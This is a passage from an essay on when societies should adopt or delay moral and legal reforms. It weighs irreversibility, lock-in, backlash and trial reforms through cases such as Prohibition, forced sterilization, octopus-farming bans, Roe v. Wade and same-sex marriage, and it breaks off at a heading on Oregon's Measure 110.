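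Buchanan and Powell mention one reason why a lost norm can be hard to rebuild. When people have internalized a norm, they follow it largely out of conscience, so more of them comply and enforcement takes fewer resources. A society that loses the norm loses this advantage too. Rebuilding is still possible, since punishment can sustain almost any norm if it is effective enough. Buchanan and Powell also note that societies often abandon a norm in stages, as when a country first permits physician-assisted suicide only under narrow conditions, which keeps any harm limited and reversible.

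Bad norms can depend on expectations just as good ones do. Once enough Chinese families had pledged to give up footbinding, the new expectations kept it from coming back. Being unable to rebuild a norm is a loss if the norm was good and an advantage if it was bad. The cautious claim therefore depends on a judgment about p, that the norm is probably worth having, and irreversibility is not evidence for that judgment.

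The other part of the claim, that reform can always wait, is true only if the opportunity will return and nothing irreplaceable will be lost in the meantime. Both conditions roughly hold for a proposal to lower the voting age from eighteen to sixteen, since any parliament can take it up and the sixteen-year-olds who miss out will be able to vote in two years. But if a proposal to teach in a language whose remaining speakers are old is delayed, those speakers may die, and there may be no later opportunity to adopt it.

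### The reformers' claim

Reformers reply that nobody can compensate people who live and die under a wrong. An American slave who died in 1850 gained nothing from abolition in 1865. The same is true of nearly every serious wrong, and it is easy to forget because the society continues after many of its members have died waiting.

People who live and die under an unjust practice are never repaid, but this is a reason to hurry reform only if a mistaken reform would not do the same to others. That condition holds when the reform would cost its opponents mostly money. When Britain passed an act in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its colonies, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and gave the slaves nothing. The government could repay the owners' losses, but no payment could have restored the years the slaves had lost. The condition fails when the reform takes something irreplaceable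 from people, because those who live and die under a mistaken reform are never repaid either.

Each claim is sound in some cases, but weaker than it seems, because the other error may be hard to undo for the same reason. It is more useful to ask which error would last longer and leave more permanent harm in a particular case.

### Prohibition and compulsory sterilization

The United States put its ban on making and selling alcohol into the Constitution, where thirteen of the forty-eight states could have blocked its repeal. The ban took effect in January 1920 and was repealed in December 1933, less than fourteen years later. Barrett gives Prohibition as an example of backlash.

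Americans could undo Prohibition partly because abstaining from alcohol had never become the custom. Millions of people kept drinking, so repeal did not have to revive the habit. Few people besides bootleggers had a financial stake in keeping the ban, and bootleggers could hardly lobby for it in public. Brewers, their former workers and a government short of tax revenue all stood to gain from repeal, especially during the Depression. But repeal did nothing for people who had gone to prison or had died from drinking poisonous liquor. Historians still disagree about how much Prohibition reduced drinking, and someone who thinks it saved many lives will regard repeal as the mistake.

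Prohibition is a poor guide to how long mistaken reforms usually last, because the Eighteenth Amendment, which established it, is the only constitutional amendment the United States has ever repealed.

Compulsory sterilization was worse. Indiana passed the first American law in 1907, about thirty states adopted one at some point, and some of these laws remained in use into the 1970s. By the usual estimate, doctors sterilized around 60,000 people under them. The states eventually repealed the laws, and the belief that sterilization was a civic duty stopped being respectable, but the injuries could not be undone.

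A few states later offered money to survivors of forced sterilization. North Carolina created its fund in 2013, when a woman sterilized at twenty in 1935 would have been ninety-eight. Compensation that late does not reach most of the people it is meant for, and it does not give anyone the children they wanted.

The decision model simplifies by treating the permanent harm of a mistaken reform (K) as a single lump. Sixty thousand operations over about seventy years is more than 800 a year, so a year's delay in repealing the laws added, on average, hundreds of permanent injuries. The total harm therefore depends heavily on how quickly a society discovers its mistake, even though nobody can undo the harm already done.

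Even with the biology of 1910, a legislator could see that sterilization was permanent, whereas a state that declined to sterilize someone could reverse that decision later. In the model's terms, K was enormous and L was small, so the laws needed an extremely strong case. Their supporters would have replied that waiting was irreversible too, because they believed "defective" heredity would spread and ruin civilization. That belief was false, but it had the same form as many sound arguments for urgency. A claim that delay would be irreversible therefore needs as much scrutiny as the claim that a reform is right. Here, acting was certain to harm identifiable people, while the harm of waiting was a speculative forecast about everyone.

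### Octopus farms and Collingridge's dilemma

In 2024, Washington and California banned octopus farming, though neither state had any octopus farms. The Washington State Senate passed *House Bill 1153* (2024) by 29 votes to 20, and the governor approved it on March 13. California's governor signed a similar ban in September, and CalMatters (2024) noted that it would be the first state law to ban the sale of farmed octopus as well. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 3162* (2024), a committee analysis of the bill, California had no octopus farms, but a Spanish company was planning one in the Canary Islands. The law student Gutzman wrote in *Washington State Enacts World’s First Legislation to Ban Octopus Farming* that no octopus farm yet existed anywhere in the world, and that the Washington bill's sponsor wanted to prevent environmental damage and the suffering of octopuses.

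The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Octopus Farming Ban (Washington)*, a campaign page, presents the bill as a chance to prohibit the industry "before it starts". A ban at that stage put nobody out of work and closed no business, but it also came when people knew least about how such farms would operate.

This predicament is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He was writing about technologies such as nuclear power, but the same thing happens with any practice that people build their lives around. California can ban octopus farming with almost no effect on anyone now living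 there, but if it banned pig farming, farmers and slaughterhouse workers would lose their livelihoods and millions of people would have to change what they eat.

A version of the decision model shows how much it matters to act before an industry is established. Suppose that octopus farming would do 10 units of harm a year if it is wrong, that a ban would do 5 units of harm a year through lost food and income if farming is harmless, and that the question will be settled in ten years. Closing an established industry would do a further 60 units of harm. A mistaken ban would then do 50 units of harm, while wrongly allowing the farms would do 160, of which 100 would come from the farming and 60 from closing the farms. The state should ban the farms now if it is more than 24 percent confident that they are wrong, because 50 / (50 + 160) is about 0.24. If closing the farms later did no harm, the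 threshold would be 33 percent.

The early ignorance may also be less serious than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that even a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. For example, the chemistry of a new engine's exhaust is well known. Most past successes in controlling environmental risks involved familiar harms like this. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, likewise note that people can avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions. Nobody had run a large octopus farm in 2024, but people knew a good deal about what crowding does to other farmed animals. They knew much less about what octopuses feel. Opening farms would not necessarily teach them more, because a farm's owners would have little reason to fund the research, and scientists can study the question in laboratories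 instead.

Late control can also work. The same law review article describes how countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and only afterwards began to clean them up. Supporters of regulation usually lost at first, but their case became easier to win as traffic grew and technology improved. According to the article, this counts as success only if the environment can recover. Individual victims often cannot recover the way a river or a city's air can, and better rules do nothing for an animal that has already lived badly and died.

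Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure, because a society can give up a small unit at little cost. He also recommended keeping several options open and managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling think that people who cite his dilemma often neglect these remedies.

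### Lock-in through interest groups

Changing a practice late is hard partly because the practice has acquired defenders. According to the law review article, groups with an interest in a technology form around it and obstruct efforts to control it. Lock-in after a reform often works the same way. Barrett imagines an education reform that strengthens teachers' unions, which then keep the school system as it is.

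A small group can defeat a much larger one because each of its members has more at stake. Suppose a rule brings 1,000 people $10,000 a year each and costs ten million people $2 a year each. The losers lose $20 million a year and the winners gain only $10 million. But none of the losers will spend an evening campaigning to save $2, while all of the winners have a strong reason to pay dues, hire lobbyists and vote on this issue alone. This makes the rule hard to repeal. Repeal also becomes more harmful once the winners have arranged their lives around the income, and a fair-minded legislature has to count that harm.

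Interests can also affect what people believe. The law review article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish the fleet can safely take. They argue that political pressure leads officials to resolve the uncertainty optimistically, so the fleet takes too many. The same may happen with a moral question when one side has money at stake. An octopus farm's investors, for example, could influence beliefs without lying, by funding the scientists who already doubted that octopuses suffer much.

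A reform can be hard to undo, which is a fair reason for caution, but the practice it would replace is often already entrenched because it has had much longer to acquire defenders. When abolitionists began campaigning, slave owners had generations of wealth invested in slavery and held seats in the legislatures that would decide its future.

Lock-in is also desirable when it protects something good. Barrett thinks it would be too simple to avoid it always, since people want institutions that solve a problem to remain stable for as long as they keep solving it. Giving women the vote shows how a reform can protect itself. A legislature that wanted to reverse it would need the support of politicians whom women had helped to elect. Reforms that benefit animals or young children lack this protection, because the beneficiaries cannot organize or vote. They depend on other people's continued attention,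 while the industries they restrict can lobby for themselves. (AI systems that automatically apply a rule might entrench it by a different route.)

### How long close votes last

Individual cases such as slavery and Prohibition cannot show how long laws typically last. To study this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that had been put to referendums in the United States since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, and traced whether each was in force in later decades. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote probably differs little from one that wins 49.5 percent, except that it becomes law, so comparing narrow winners with narrow losers shows the effect of passing. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

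A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 percent of the narrowly adopted policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones. Many of the rejected policies passed within the first few years or decades, but few passed after that. The pattern was similar for left-wing and right-wing policies and across subjects. It was no weaker for policies with large effects on government budgets, so it isn't limited to trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal.

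His explanation gives interest groups a smaller role than the theory of lock-in would suggest. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies created their own support. The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop paying attention. An issue reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and the voters' decision stays in place after that interest fades. Policies that directly affected many people, or that newspapers had covered heavily, were less likely to last. Prohibition fits this pattern because it continued to hold the public's attention.

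The results are awkward for the cautious claim. A society that rejects a reform is legally free to adopt it later, but more than 60 percent of the narrowly rejected policies were not in force a century later. Advocates of policy change often assume that a successful campaign brings a law forward by only about five years, and Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times that. If he is right, missing an opportunity does much more harm than either side usually supposes. But reformers should also worry about this persistence, because about 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies survived too, and some of those were presumably mistakes.

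Suppose that mistakes last as long as sound decisions do. A century later, about 80 in 100 mistaken adoptions and 60 in 100 mistaken rejections would still be in force. If the two errors did equal harm each year and these shares applied throughout, reform would be justified when the probability that it is right exceeds 80 / (80 + 60), or about 0.57. In this rough calculation, the difference in persistence supports only a slight preference for caution, not the claim that reforms can always wait.

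Societies probably reverse mistakes somewhat more often than sound decisions, which would shorten both kinds of error. Close votes may also be atypical. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect of passing a proposal with more than 55 percent support was about a quarter smaller after a century, because such proposals were more likely to pass eventually anyway. He has too few votes on any single kind of policy to tell whether some, such as pollution rules, follow a different pattern. All of this evidence concerns laws, and Freitas-Groff guesses, with great uncertainty, that cultural changes last less long. His data also do not measure the harm people suffered while a law was in force.

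The octopus bans in Washington and California would be easy to repeal because no interest group there depends on them, but repeal may still be unlikely because few people in either state have any reason to raise the subject again. If a mistaken ban lasted fifty years instead of ten, the loss would be 250 instead of 50, and the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.24 to 0.61. If the farms would also resist closure for fifty years, the loss from wrongly allowing them would be 560, and the threshold would fall to 0.31. The case for the early ban therefore depends on whether an established industry would be harder to close than a forgotten ban would be to repeal. The example of the pig industry suggests that it would be, and a legislature could strengthen the case by setting a date to reconsider the ban.

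### Sorting reforms

The table compares the two errors for six reforms. The error that is harder to undo is not always worse, since a mild permanent harm can matter less than a terrible one that ends in ten years.

| Reform | If adopting it is a mistake | If failing to adopt it is a mistake | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sterilization | The injuries last for life | The state can still pass the law later | Error of commission |
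| Dropping a good-faith norm, such as paying at an unattended stall | Rebuilding trust takes long and costly enforcement | People can still drop the norm later | Error of commission |
| Prohibition of alcohol | Repeal is possible, but deaths and prison terms are permanent | A ban is possible later, but deaths from drinking are permanent | Neither, clearly |
| Abolition of slavery | Owners lose wealth, which a state can repay | Slaves lose their lives to slavery | Error of omission |
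| Teaching in a dying language | Schools lose money and time | The last speakers die | Error of omission |
| Banning octopus farming before any farm opens | Repeal is cheap, though perhaps nobody will press for it | Owners and workers resist closure | Error of omission, probably |

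## Reforms that are right but too early

In Freitas-Groff's referendum data, laws that narrowly pass usually last and laws that narrowly fail often never return, which is a reason to seize an opportunity for reform. People who worry about premature reform think some opportunities are better missed, because a society that adopts the right reform too soon can end up further from it than if nobody had tried.

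In the argument against acting early, a court or narrow majority imposes a reform that most people do not yet accept. Opponents who had paid little attention organize, and candidates win office by promising repeal. Politicians who backed the reform lose their seats, and their successors avoid the subject. Voters remember the reform as something the country tried and gave up, so lasting change comes later than it would have if support had been left to grow.

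A variant of the decision model shows what this argument needs. Suppose the reform is right, and that a country which waits w years will be ready for it, so that a reform adopted then will last. A reform adopted now has a probability q of lasting. If it fails, lasting reform arrives b years from now. Each year without the reform does harm D, so waiting costs Dw and trying now has an expected cost of (1 − q)Db. Trying now is better if

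q > 1 − w/b

If a country would be ready for a reform in 10 years, but a failed attempt now would delay lasting reform until 30 years from now, it should try now only if the reform has at least a two in three chance of lasting. If failure would delay it until 15 years from now, a one in three chance is enough. If failure would cause no extra delay, any chance is enough.

D does not appear in the result because both options are measured in years of the same wrong. Reformers therefore can't answer the argument by stressing how terrible the wrong is, since their critics think haste will prolong it. Critics must show not only that a backlash would occur but that it would delay lasting reform past the date when waiting would have achieved it. The formula leaves out any good the reform does before its opponents reverse it, which favours acting early, and any new harm the backlash does, which favours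 waiting.

### Court decisions and backlash

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who argued women's rights cases in the 1970s and joined the US Supreme Court in 1993, supported a right to abortion but criticized *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established one. The law review article *Was Justice Ginsburg Roe-ght?* dates the criticism to a lecture she gave in 1984. She returned to it in *Speaking in a Judicial Voice* (1992) and discussed it at length with the law professor Geoffrey Stone in *Roe at 40* (2013). People who think abortion is wrong regard *Roe* as an ordinary error of commission, but Ginsburg's criticism is addressed to people who think the Court reached the right conclusion.

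The Texas law in *Roe* allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. Ginsburg would have struck down that law, one of the most extreme, and left other restrictions for later cases. The Court instead set rules for each stage of pregnancy that invalidated even the most liberal state laws. A few states, including New York, already allowed early abortion, and others allowed it on grounds such as rape or the woman's health. Ginsburg expected more states to follow, as they had with divorce. New York granted divorces only for adultery when she was young, but every state later adopted some form of no-fault divorce within a ten-year period. She thought *Roe* stopped a similar movement on abortion and gave opponents a single target, a ruling by "nine unelected old men".

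Stone, who clerked at the Court that year, gave several reasons for doubt. Seven of the nine justices supported *Roe*, most of the public approved, and the reaction outside the Catholic Church was fairly muted. When John Paul Stevens was nominated to the Court two years later, senators asked him no questions about abortion. Stone thinks the bitter conflict began some years afterwards, when the Republican Party used the issue to draw Catholics away from the Democrats. The states were also not moving steadily in one direction before *Roe*. New York's legislature voted to repeal its liberal law, and only Governor Nelson Rockefeller's veto saved it. Stone suggested that without *Roe*, perhaps ten states would have allowed abortion even forty years later. Ginsburg replied that women could travel to those states, though she acknowledged that poor women often could not.

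The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, and about a dozen states soon banned most abortions. Ginsburg's supporters can cite this as proof that *Roe* was vulnerable, while Stone's can answer that party politics would have produced the same fight whatever the Court had written. Anyone who thinks *Roe* was right also has to count the 49 years it lasted as a reason to doubt that it came too early.

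Another of Ginsburg's cases shows how hard it is to tell bad timing from good. In *Frontiero v. Richardson*, also from 1973, she asked the Court to treat sex discrimination with the same suspicion as race discrimination. She expected the justices to need four or five cases before they agreed. Four agreed at once, one short of a majority. Two others were sympathetic but wanted to wait, because the states were still considering the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written sex equality into the Constitution. Justice William Brennan warned them that the step would be even harder if the amendment failed. The amendment did fail, and the Court has never gone beyond the weaker standard it adopted in 1976. Ginsburg thought Brennan should have held back his opinion until he had a fifth vote, but Stone doubted that this would have helped. The outcome is consistent with either Brennan moving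 too soon or his two colleagues waiting too long.

The legal historian Michael Klarman argues more broadly that court decisions provoke backlash. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Ten years later, barely one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. According to Klarman, *Brown* made race the dominant issue in Southern politics, so moderates lost elections to candidates who promised total resistance.

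The rest of Klarman's account, though, gives less support to advocates of patience. Some of those hardliners used police dogs and fire hoses on civil rights marchers. This appalled television viewers elsewhere in the country, and their outrage helped pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If Klarman is right, the backlash against *Brown* was severe but also brought lasting reform sooner, so b was smaller than w. Southern resistance also predated *Brown*. In 1948, segregationists left the Democratic Party to run their own presidential candidate, who carried four states.

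### Bentham's silence

Some reformers worry so much about timing that they never make their case in public. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote several essays against criminalizing sodomy, when England hanged men for it, and published none of them. Before the Reform Act of 1832, he also argued for giving all men the vote. He told colleagues that he would have included women, but that the ridicule would have ended his chance of winning the vote for men.

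Bentham gave up one demand on the vote to improve the chances of another. That can be sensible, although the 1832 act left most men, as well as women, without the vote. Timing is a weaker justification for his silence on sodomy. No parliament of his day was likely to act on his essays, so there would have been no reform for opponents to reverse. Publishing them would have risked his reputation and perhaps his other causes, but it could hardly have made things worse for the men the law threatened.

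Bentham's silence also did harm that he could not easily see, because other people who privately doubted the law had no way of learning that a famous philosopher agreed with them. If everyone in that position waits until the public seems ready, opinion will look more hostile than it is and the right time will never seem to come. In 1967, England and Wales stopped punishing consenting men for sex in private. One of Bentham's main essays on the subject was first published in 1978, eleven years later.

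### King's reply to the charge of bad timing

In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama publicly called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham "unwise and untimely". They urged black residents to pursue their rights through negotiation and the courts. Martin Luther King, who was in jail for marching, replied in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail".

King wrote that he had never taken part in a campaign that seemed well timed to people who had not suffered much from segregation, and that "wait" had almost always meant "never". Birmingham's black leaders had already tried negotiating, but merchants broke their promise to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores. King thought demonstrations were necessary to pressure the city into negotiating seriously.

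King also rejected the idea that time would cure injustice, arguing that time is neutral and people can use it well or badly. In terms of the formula, he denied that w is fixed. If a society becomes ready for reform only because people push for it, a movement that waits for the society to be ready makes the wait longer. Anyone who recommends patience should therefore be able to say what will change in the meantime and who will change it.

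King thought timing mattered. The organizers had postponed the Birmingham protests until after a mayoral election, and then again until after the run-off, so that nobody could use the demonstrations to cloud the issues.

King's claim that time is neutral is too strong for some issues. Opinion can change without much campaigning, for instance when younger people who already hold different views replace older voters. A reformer who can see this happening has a better reason to wait than King had in Birmingham. King was also defending a protest, and a failed protest does not result in a repealed law. His argument is therefore stronger against people who want campaigners to keep quiet than against Ginsburg, who wanted a court to rule more narrowly.

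### Evidence from same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage is a good test of the backlash argument because researchers measured attitudes before and after the law changed. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of earlier research, describes four responses that the political scientists Flores and Barclay thought possible. The public might turn against gay people, come to see their rights as more legitimate, become more polarized, or not change its views.

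Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, define opinion backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift against a policy or group in response to an event that threatens the status quo. In an experiment described in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), they recruited 2,402 people online and randomly assigned each to read one of four news stories. In one, a court legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another the legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. Respondents then reported how warmly they felt toward gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

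The stories about gay rights produced no backlash, even among evangelical Christians and people who favour social hierarchy. If each of the four groups had about 600 people, the experiment would usually have detected a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations between two of them, so it could hardly have missed a large one. It was less sensitive for subgroups. If only 100 evangelicals read each story, for example, a shift among them would have had to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be detected as reliably.

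An invented story is a weak substitute for a real change in the law, so Bishin and colleagues also surveyed a new sample just after two Supreme Court rulings favoured gay rights in June 2013. Opinions were almost the same as before. But a survey taken within days of the rulings cannot detect a reaction that takes opponents a year to organize.

In 2010, Iowa voters removed three of the judges who had legalized same-sex marriage the year before. Many people consider this the textbook case of anti-gay backlash. In *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2024), Bishin and colleagues attribute the opposition to leaders, mainly white evangelicals, who mobilized people to gain political power. Even if they are right, a reform can still come too early, because it can fail when its existing opponents vote in greater numbers, even if nobody changes their mind. The thirteen American states that wrote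 bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions in 2004, after a Massachusetts court ruled in favour of it, could have done so without any shift in opinion.

*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) found more support for the backlash argument. The researchers used about a million responses, collected over twelve years, that measured either stated attitudes or automatic associations. Because states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, they could compare trends before and after each change. Bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast after a state legalized same-sex marriage. But in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015, bias rose after the ruling, according to Religion Clause's *How Did Government Action On Gay Marriage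 Affect Attitudes?* (2019).

Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suggested in a statement from McGill University (2019) that support in those states had not yet reached the tipping point at which most people would accept the ruling. This comes close to saying that the reform was too early there. But states did not adopt the reform at random. The early adopters were probably those where attitudes were about to improve fastest anyway, and Hehman acknowledged that the effect might run in both directions. The 15 states also differed from the rest in many other ways, and the period after the ruling included the 2016 presidential campaign.

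The rise does not seem to have altered the national trend for long. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests taken by visitors to a research website between 2007 and 2020. Attitudes from 2017 to 2020 mostly followed the trend predicted from earlier data, and implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65 percent over the whole period. These visitors are not a random sample of Americans, and a national average can hide a lasting rise in some states. Still, the ruling remained in force a decade later, contrary to what the argument about untimely reforms predicts.

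Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel of Northwestern University found that acceptance of gay people peaked in 2020 (Survey Center on American Life, 2026). Bias has since risen, and it has risen more among people under 25, whose bias had previously fallen the most, according to The College Fix's *Anti-gay prejudice increasing among young people, Northwestern professors say*. Charlesworth and Finkel blame social instability and hostility toward the establishment. They also looked at whether spillover from the backlash against transgender rights or talk of "grooming" had caused the rise. QNotes' *Is anti-LGBTQ bias on the rise in America?* quotes them as finding no meaningful correlation with either.

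Bias had long been declining and began to rise only five years after the ruling, which is poor evidence that the ruling came too early. The rise does suggest that waiting for public acceptance is less safe than it sounds, because acceptance can fall again. Buchanan and Powell link the inclusion of outsiders to safety and prosperity, and argue that it can erode when conditions become harsher. If they are right, a reform adopted when support is at its highest may still face lower support later.

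Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage soon after its voters rejected one version of it. In November 2018, fewer than a third of voters supported including it in the Civil Code, while a majority preferred a separate law, according to *Preference about Laws for the Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Relationships*. The legislature passed a separate law, which took effect in May 2019. Huang and Liang (2022), in *Effects of Same-Sex Marriage Legalization for Sexual Minority Men in Taiwan*, surveyed 863 gay and bisexual men that month and again 17 months later. In the second survey, the men reported fewer symptoms of depression and less stress from prejudice, and more of them had come out to their families. The study had no comparison group, so other events might explain some of the improvement. But the separate law let these men marry without waiting for voters to accept the original proposal.

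### The record of warnings

Reformers often reply to warnings by pointing out how many earlier ones proved false. Buchanan and Powell list predictions that interracial marriage would cause social chaos or the degeneration of the "white race", that legalizing gay sex would unravel the social fabric, and that same-sex marriage would damage marriage. In vitro fertilization prompted similar alarm in the 1970s.

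Researchers can check some of these predictions. *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage* (Dinno and Whitney, 2013) analysed marriage rates in every American state from 1989 to 2009 and found that same-sex marriages and civil unions had no significant effect on opposite-sex marriage rates. Only a handful of states had same-sex marriage by 2009, so the study could have missed a small effect. Some opponents also worried about the meaning of marriage, which marriage rates do not measure.

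Other warnings are harder to judge. The columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in First Things' *Sometimes you ought to panic when you're sliding down the slippery slope* (2012), argues that without meaningful regulation, in vitro fertilization brought the kind of consequences its early critics feared. For example, fertility clinics routinely discard embryos. People who think embryos have a right to life consider that a disaster, while others may not see it as a harm at all.

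Even if every warning on Buchanan and Powell's list was false, the list would be a biased sample. People call a reform moral progress partly because it lasted, so failures such as Prohibition and compulsory sterilization are left off. Suppose a society adopts 100 controversial reforms, of which 60 are right and 40 are mistaken, and opponents predict disaster every time. The society later reverses 30 of the mistaken reforms and 10 of the right ones. Of the 60 that survive, 50 are right, or 83 percent, compared with 60 percent of all the reforms adopted. Someone who looks only at the survivors will therefore overestimate how often reforms are right. If people who grow up under the 10 surviving mistakes see nothing wrong with them, they will think every surviving reform was right.

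Some sound reforms look like mistakes for a long time. After the Civil War, the United States gave black men the vote, but by the early twentieth century Southern states had taken it away from nearly all of them. For decades, leading American historians called the attempt a foolish experiment, though few would say so now. The reform was arguably premature, but it also failed largely because the federal government stopped enforcing it. The Fifteenth Amendment survived, and Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

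When a warning persuaded a society not to act, there is also no record of what would have happened if it had acted. Some of those warnings may have prevented disasters, while others only prolonged a wrong.

The raw record of successes therefore can't supply p, the probability that a given reform is right. A better estimate would start with a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every moral reform that one legislature debated in 1900, including those it rejected. Freitas-Groff's referendums are a sample of this kind, but he traced whether policies lasted, not whether they were right. Researchers would still have to judge each reform by present-day values, which the surviving reforms helped shape.

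The record is more useful for estimating the harm of a mistaken reform. Predictions that society will collapse have a poor record even for reforms that failed. The United States survived Prohibition, for example. Someone who hears such a prediction about a new reform can reasonably lower their estimates of C and K, the yearly and permanent harm the reform would do if it is a mistake, without becoming more confident that the reform is right.

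## Trial reforms and built-in reversal

A trial reform is limited in place, time or scope so that people can observe its effects and undo it. A country unsure whether to ban boxing, for example, could ban it in one province, for five years, or only for fighters under twenty-one, instead of banning it completely or waiting.

Trial bans look attractive in the decision model. Suppose again that boxing does 10 units of harm a year if it is wrong, and that a national ban does 10 units a year if it is a mistake. Debate alone would take ten years to settle whether boxing is wrong. A ban anywhere in the country would settle it in four, but a mistaken national ban would take another six years to repeal. A trial covers a fifth of the population and ends automatically after four years, when the country either extends the ban to everyone or drops it.

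| | Cost if the ban is right | Cost if the ban is a mistake | Expected cost if p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ban boxing everywhere now | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Ban it in a fifth of the country | 32 | 8 | 20 |

If the ban is right, a fifth of the country gets relief at once and the rest waits four years instead of ten. If it is a mistake, the harm stays small and ends on schedule. With these numbers, the trial is the best choice for anyone who puts p between about 0.11 and 0.74. Anyone who puts p higher should want a national ban now, because a trial would let a probable wrong continue in most of the country.

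Nearly all of this advantage comes from learning. If the trial taught nothing, the yearly cost of banning boxing in a fifth of the country would lie between the cost of doing nothing and the cost of a full ban, so one of those would be at least as good. A trial is therefore worth running only if people can tell afterwards whether it worked, which is often difficult.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of learning by trying. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because people are fallible, they should be free to make "experiments of living" that show in practice what different ways of life are worth. His experimenters were mostly individuals and voluntary groups. He disliked Mormon polygamy but opposed using force against it, as long as dissatisfied members were free to leave. That condition makes Mill's experiments easy to defend, since people who think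 an experiment is a mistake can stay out of it, whereas they cannot opt out of a law.

Karl Popper extended the idea to government in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time and aims to remove the worst evils. If a new system of unemployment insurance fails, the damage is limited and officials can adjust the system. If a redesign of the whole economy fails, nobody can tell which of the many changes was responsible. A piecemeal reform can still apply to a whole country, as a new tax does, because everything else stays the same.

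The staged de-moralization of physician-assisted suicide that Buchanan and Powell describe is piecemeal in the same sense. Oregon did roughly this in 1997, when it let doctors prescribe lethal drugs only to adults expected to die within six months and required a second doctor to agree. It has published yearly figures ever since. Opponents who predicted that doctors would pressure the poor or the disabled could check that prediction against the figures, although yearly counts can't show every kind of pressure.

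### Barrett on complexity and self-improvement

Barrett's more general reason for trials is that societies are too complex for anyone to predict the effects of large changes. He distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Combinatorial complexity means that institutions alter each other's effects. Generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but together they could attract more newcomers than the programmes can support. Transitional complexity means that one change affects which later changes are possible. If a country opened its borders first, public support for welfare might fall, as some studies suggest, and the generous programmes might never pass.

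Prediction errors also compound. An economist who is slightly wrong about the effects of a minimum wage and a corporate tax cut will be more wrong about the two together, and far more wrong about a redesigned economy. Barrett concludes that nobody can identify the ideally just society with enough confidence to sacrifice present justice for it. But people are much better at judging a change after it happens than at predicting its effects, so he treats proposed reforms as hypotheses to test.

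Barrett therefore proposes to judge institutions partly by how "progressive" they are, meaning how well they improve. This depends on learning, which requires people to monitor reforms and remember the results, and on selection, which requires some way to keep reforms that work and drop those that don't. A country might reasonably choose a reform it expects to do slightly less good now if it would learn more from that reform. He adds that legislators should count it against an unpopular reform if passing it would make people distrust the process meant to correct mistakes.

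Nobody knows what an ideally progressive society looks like, but Barrett argues that people do not need to know, because they can fix visible faults one at a time. One such fault, which he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that politicians have to oversell a reform to get it passed, and then have a motive to prevent anyone from measuring whether it delivered what they promised.

### Ways to limit a reform

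The most familiar way to try a reform is to let one jurisdiction go first. Barrett calls the general approach polycentricity, in which several places try different rules at once and learn from each other. American states began legalizing cannabis for adults in this way in 2012, which let researchers compare states that had changed their laws with states that had not, and so learn about effects that earlier debate could not have settled. *The Links Between Cannabis and Crime* (2026), a review of such studies, reports large falls in adult cannabis arrests, little change in violent crime and perhaps a modest rise in some property crimes. Racial disparities in the justice system did not shrink meaningfully, although some had hoped they would.

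A society can also reform in stages, beginning with the cases where the argument is strongest or a mistake would do least harm. This can be cruelly slow when the old practice is clearly wrong. Pennsylvania's abolition act of 1780 freed only children born to slaves after it passed, and only when they turned twenty-eight.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain included one in the 1965 act that abolished hanging for murder. The act was to lapse in July 1970, restoring the old law, unless both houses of Parliament voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. Abolitionists took a risk by accepting the clause, but it gave hesitant members of Parliament a reason to vote for a reform they might otherwise have refused.

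A scheduled review is weaker than a sunset clause. The legislature must reconsider the law on a set date, but if nobody acts the law stays in force, whereas under a sunset clause it would expire. In Freitas-Groff's referendum data, laws seem to last mainly through inattention, so what happens when nobody acts matters. A sunset clause therefore suits a reform whose mistakes would be worse than its absence. If the wrong that the reform corrects is worse, a review is safer, because under a sunset clause a busy legislature could bring that wrong back by forgetting to vote.

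### Oregon's Measure 110

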